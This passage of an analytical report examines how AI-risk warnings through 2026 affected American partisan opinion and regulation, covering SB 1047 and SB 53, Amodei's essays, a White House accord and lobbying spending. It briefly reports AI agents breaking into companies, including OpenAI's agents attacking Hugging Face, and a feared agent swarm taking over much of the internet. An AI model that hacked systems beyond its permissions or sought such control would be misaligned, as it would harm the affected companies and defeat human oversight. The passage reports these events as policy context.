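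Most Americans also distrust company leaders. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in them, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether the executives' calls for caution made them more trusted or less. Some people may have admired the executives' candour, while others may have asked why the executives were still building something they considered dangerous.

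### How the parties changed places

The Annenberg study found that views of AI science were less divided by party than views of climate science or science in general. Its lead author, Dror Walter, said AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The best evidence on what happened next comes from Pew, which has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The wording was slightly different in the first year.

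| Year | More concerned, all adults | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | +7 |

The only large change in the total came between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. Public warnings multiplied in 2023, but many people also first used or read about ChatGPT that year, so this rise too has more than one possible cause. Overall concern then stayed almost level for three years, as a 10-point fall among Republicans nearly cancelled out a 10-point rise among Democrats. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

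The parties also switched places on whether they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected it to. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did.

Pew published these results on 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon's resignation, but conducted the interviews from 22 to 28 June. The September warnings therefore can't explain why the parties changed places. A more likely cause is the change of president in 2025, which The Washington Times (2026) connects with a similar split over AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, the parties rated those companies about equally in 2024. Two years later Republicans were more favourable, and the newspaper writes that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of them. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of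 AI itself had become more positive over the past year.

The polls taken after the warnings show wider gaps than Pew's:

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
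| The same poll | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| The same poll | High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |

These are different questions, so their results don't show that the gap between the parties has tripled since June. Donald Trump had by then rejected calls to slow AI down, and Democrats may have answered the question about its pace partly with him in mind. The widest gap is on inequality, which divided the parties long before AI. They disagreed much less on aims, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll giving high priority to human control and to protecting workers. If Pew repeats its question in 2027, the results will show whether the split has grown since the warnings.

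It is less clear whether the split has reached AI scientists. The later party figures cover the technology, its risks and the companies, and someone can dislike a company without doubting the researchers. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no party difference over AI's risk to society (48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans rated it in the top two of five categories), but they did find one over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. The parties can therefore differ over scientists without differing over AI's dangers, and researchers would have to repeat the Annenberg ratings to find out whether views of AI scientists have since divided in the same way.

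## What happened to regulation after public warnings

Most Americans already wanted rules for AI before the warnings of September 2026, so a warning may have had no effect on a law that followed it. Researchers can use process tracing to look for an effect. They would check whether officials decided to act after hearing the warning, and whether some of them mention it when explaining their reasons. They would also check whether the law contains something that the warning called for and that other pressures would probably not have produced.

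### The letters of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
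| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order |

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement. In a speech on 26 October he read out the one-sentence statement, though he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk. The speech is unusually direct evidence that he had the statement in mind. But Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement, and his office's summary of the meeting mentioned existential threats, so he may have been responding to what they told him in private. He also wanted Britain to lead in AI, which was a reason to hold a summit whatever the warnings.

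At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration put no legal duty on any company, and Sunak had said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate. The warnings helped get governments to discuss extinction, but no British law followed.

The American order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This requirement fits the concerns of the 2023 letters well. However, seven companies had already promised the White House in July that they would test their models, and most of the order dealt with other things. Wang describes "safety" in the order as covering everything from civil rights and disruption at work to biosecurity. The 2022 blueprint, written before ChatGPT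 came out, had already called for independent audits and protection against discrimination.

White House officials also gave other reasons for the order. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had learned how software can clone a voice. At Camp David, Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. The letters could plausibly have led to the reporting clause, but they are a poor explanation of the order as a whole.

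Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised, on the ground that it hindered innovation. It had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had passed no law to back it up, so he could undo it without Congress.

### California moves from prevention to disclosure

The link between a warning and a bill is much closer in California. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, and its political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent AI models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang points out that a model could be safe by this standard and still fail the 2022 blueprint's test, for instance by discriminating, and that the reverse could also happen.

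Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of where people used them, even though a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. His objection resembles Dobbe's argument that safety depends on the setting.

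Newsom's later actions cast doubt on that explanation. A year after the veto he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. Industry opposition explains both decisions better. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, and Newsom had worried publicly about its effect on a business that matters a great deal to California. SB 53 dropped the duties that would have cost the companies most:

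| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Forbidden | No equivalent ban |
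| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both include catastrophe in their definitions, but SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent a disaster, while SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose how they plan to prevent one. In Casper and colleagues' terms, California dropped the substantive rules and kept much of the process regulation. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047 had recommended this emphasis on transparency.

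Colorado made a similar change to its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with a present harm, discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and the state rewrote the Act before any court had ruled. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement based on notices, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped important testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Disclosure therefore seems to be what survives when industry resists an AI law, whatever harm the law addresses.

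Some of the abandoned duties have since come back. Illinois now has an audit law, a check that California had dropped. Newsom signed further AI bills in September 2026, and Social Europe reports that he also told state authorities to develop new safety proposals, possibly including a "kill switch" for frontier models. SB 1047 would have required something very similar two years earlier. By the time Newsom acted, AI agents had broken into real companies, a well-known researcher had resigned in protest and an election was close, so no single cause stands out.

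### A resignation, an essay and an accord

Jacob Coxon's warning of 8 September 2026 was much more specific than the extinction statement. In a thread reproduced in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he wrote that AI developers privately believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' abilities might be necessary. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The estimate was his own, although the summary at the top of The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes it to the company.

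Lawmakers responded the next day. *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called it "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill on AI kill switches. Lieu's joke shows that he already had the bill and many other reasons for it. Cruz and Senator Bernie Sanders had also been working on legislation before Coxon resigned.

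The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the resignation united three senators with opposing views on AI behind one piece of legislation, which years of hearings had failed to do. But the parties were already cooperating on AI safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte had produced in June. Lawmakers already had the idea, but the resignation thread gave them a reason to talk about their bills and perhaps to hurry.

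Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

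1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes, this lets other people check what the company does but does not slow it down. The second step would need an exemption from American antitrust law, since competitors can't normally agree to restrict what they produce. Amodei's essay doesn't mention Coxon, and he may have been writing it before the resignation, so its appearance four days afterward is only weak evidence that the resignation prompted it.

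Trump rejected the proposal at once. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, his third such rejection in three days by the count in Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

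- **Controls:** each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
- **Internal oversight:** a team inside the company checks that the controls work.
- **External review:** an independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- **The board:** an independent committee receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal duties. Trump could therefore sign it without abandoning any position he had stated on 14 September.

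The incidents and the essay probably influenced what the accord covers. Under one clause, companies should make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done. The external review resembles Amodei's first step but is weaker, because his evaluators would work inside the company and could publish unfavourable findings. The accord's lack of legal force reflects what Trump was willing to accept.

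### The midterms and Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). AI was a campaign issue, but much of the argument was about data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them. Those votes may have had more to do with electricity bills than with fear of human extinction.

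Several federal bills were already waiting. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes these among many others:

| Bill | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026) | Safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports; the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
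| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the government could order them to after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since the election. The June draft would have stopped states from making their own rules in this area for three years (preemption), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Trahan's new version would override only the weaker state laws. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new clause on self-improvement closely matches what Coxon and Amodei had warned about,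 so it is the best candidate so far for a direct effect of the September warnings on a bill. However, Democrats had also just won a large majority, so Trahan had less need to compromise.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asks for binding legislation. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

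By 4 December Congress had passed none of this. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a law should include or whether it should override state rules, though it reports that urgency had grown that week.

The new Democratic majority would have difficulty passing bills. Most need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House.

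### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but many of its rules were due to apply later. The strictest rules for users and suppliers concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, and the resulting law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

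Officials argued that Europe needed to be more competitive. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and that its digital rules held companies back. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to parts of the EU's AI Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay of its own. It could also cite a practical reason, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules. All these pressures favored a delay, and the documents don't show which was decisive.

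Warnings about dangers other than extinction can have an effect. Draghi's report warned of economic decline, and European officials acted on it. The break-in at Hugging Face became public only days before the Omnibus took effect, too late to influence a text that had been under negotiation since the previous autumn.

The delay also applied mainly to rules against present harms. The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, stayed in place. The companies that asked for the delay were worried about costs, and the officials who granted it talked about growth, so warnings about extinction had little to do with it. Ethics researchers who fear that such warnings draw regulators away from discrimination might still see the delay as confirmation.

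### China, "doomers" and the Trojan horse

Opponents of regulation in Washington most often answer the warnings by saying that China will win if America slows down. In CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), Trump says that only China is happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. But Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Chinese officials called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. A slowdown limited to American companies would help China, but one that included export controls on chips might hurt it. Amodei's proposal was closer to the second, so Trump's objection applies more to a unilateral pause than to the plan he was rejecting.

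"Doomer" is a label for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Using it criticizes their temperament without addressing their argument. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused him of doomerism, hype and regulatory capture. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance made a similar criticism more politely when he said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

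By September 2026 Vance was questioning motives instead. He told reporters that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to assume that Amodei is sincere, but notes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf shares Vance's suspicion but favors the opposite policy, that governments should write the rules.

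### The money on each side

Much of the lobbying money in 2026 went through super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Two of the largest AI groups wanted opposite things. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
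| Backers | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The winning percentages are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looks at competitive races and counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve races with a known result. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These losses don't show that voters rejected candidates because of AI money, since Democrats did well almost everywhere and much of the money had gone to Republicans.

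The clearest contest was a New York primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him. Bores lost. Brockman then cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, so the group lost more money by winning the race than it had spent on it. The group also failed to secure the loyalty of some winners it had backed. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

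Individual donors spent far more than either group. Musk put over $445 million into the election, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Little of this spending was about AI safety alone. The two AI groups had roughly equal budgets, but the side that opposes regulation needs less money because it is easier to block a bill than to pass one.

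### Do companies warn to shut out their rivals?

The theory behind the capture charge is that a large company might welcome a safety law because it would burden smaller rivals more. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million would spend 10%.

If this were the main motive, the companies whose leaders signed warnings should have supported binding bills. Their records differ widely:

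| Company | Public warning | SB 1047 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Its president helped to fund Leading the Future |
| Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Signed the voluntary accord, as all five companies did |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed SB 53 and helps to fund Public First |
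| xAI | Musk signed the pause letter | Musk supported it | Sued over Colorado's AI Act |
| Meta | Its leaders signed neither | Opposed | Set up its own political groups to back candidates friendly to AI |

OpenAI and Google opposed the one bill that would have turned their leaders' warning into law, so they don't fit the capture theory. Their behaviour does fit the charge that a company can gain a reputation for responsibility from a warning while avoiding legal duties. OpenAI argued in 2024 that such rules should be federal, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing at the time.

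Anthropic's record is harder to interpret, because a company might have supported SB 53 either out of sincere concern for safety or to burden its rivals. The law's design helps to distinguish these motives. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small competitors escape them, and the $5 million in the example would be less than 1% of a covered company's revenue. The law would therefore be a poor way to shut out start-ups. thezvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption. A large company that mainly wanted convenience would prefer one national rule to many state ones, as the industry's representative argued at the panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

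The charge is stronger against limits on the pace of progress. If every company must improve its models at the same slow rate, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. An antitrust exemption would also let the largest companies discuss their plans with one another. These are good reasons for a public body to set and enforce any such limit, but they don't show that a limit would be a mistake. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause is a reason not to rely on the company's word in the meantime.

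### GPT-2 and crying wolf

Even sincere warnings could do damage if they turn out to be false alarms and people stop listening. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published a small version and held back the full one because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Journalists turned this into a story about an AI too dangerous to release.

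Judging by how people used GPT-2, the alarm was false. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A determined spammer would not have had to wait for OpenAI, since two computer science graduates built their own copy in August with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI had nevertheless identified the right kinds of misuse, though it overestimated the first model that seemed capable of them. Within a few years people were using better models for fake news sites, fraud and impersonation, and a September 2026 Anthropic report documents criminals using Claude for fraud and hacking. Staged release also gave outside researchers nine months to study how convincing the model's texts were and how to detect them, with little downside for anybody.

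Critics still bring up GPT-2 when an AI company warns about its own product, but the episode did not obviously weaken later warnings. The pause letter drew wide support four years later, and a prime minister read the extinction statement aloud. Nobody measured how much people believed OpenAI before and after 2019, so some loss of trust could have gone unnoticed. The officials who rejected regulation in 2025 and 2026 mostly talked about China, innovation and the companies' motives. They rarely mentioned failed predictions, which suggests that conflicts of interest have damaged the warners' credibility more than false alarms have.

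Research on tornadoes supports the worry in principle. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But a tornado warning covers one place for less than an hour, and everyone there soon learns whether it was right. The extinction statement gave no date, so a year without a catastrophe can't prove it wrong.

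A quiet year is also weak evidence against a warning that gives a low probability. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe this decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and someone thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, that person's confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50% to 47%, because both experts thought a safe decade was likely. The public may not reason this way, and campaigners make it harder to do so when they say AI "could kill us all" without giving a probability.

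The warnings of September 2026 are easier to check because they included dates. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning end between March and September 2027. By then, evaluators could test whether a swarm of agents can take over large parts of a simulated internet, even if no swarm has tried to take over the real one.
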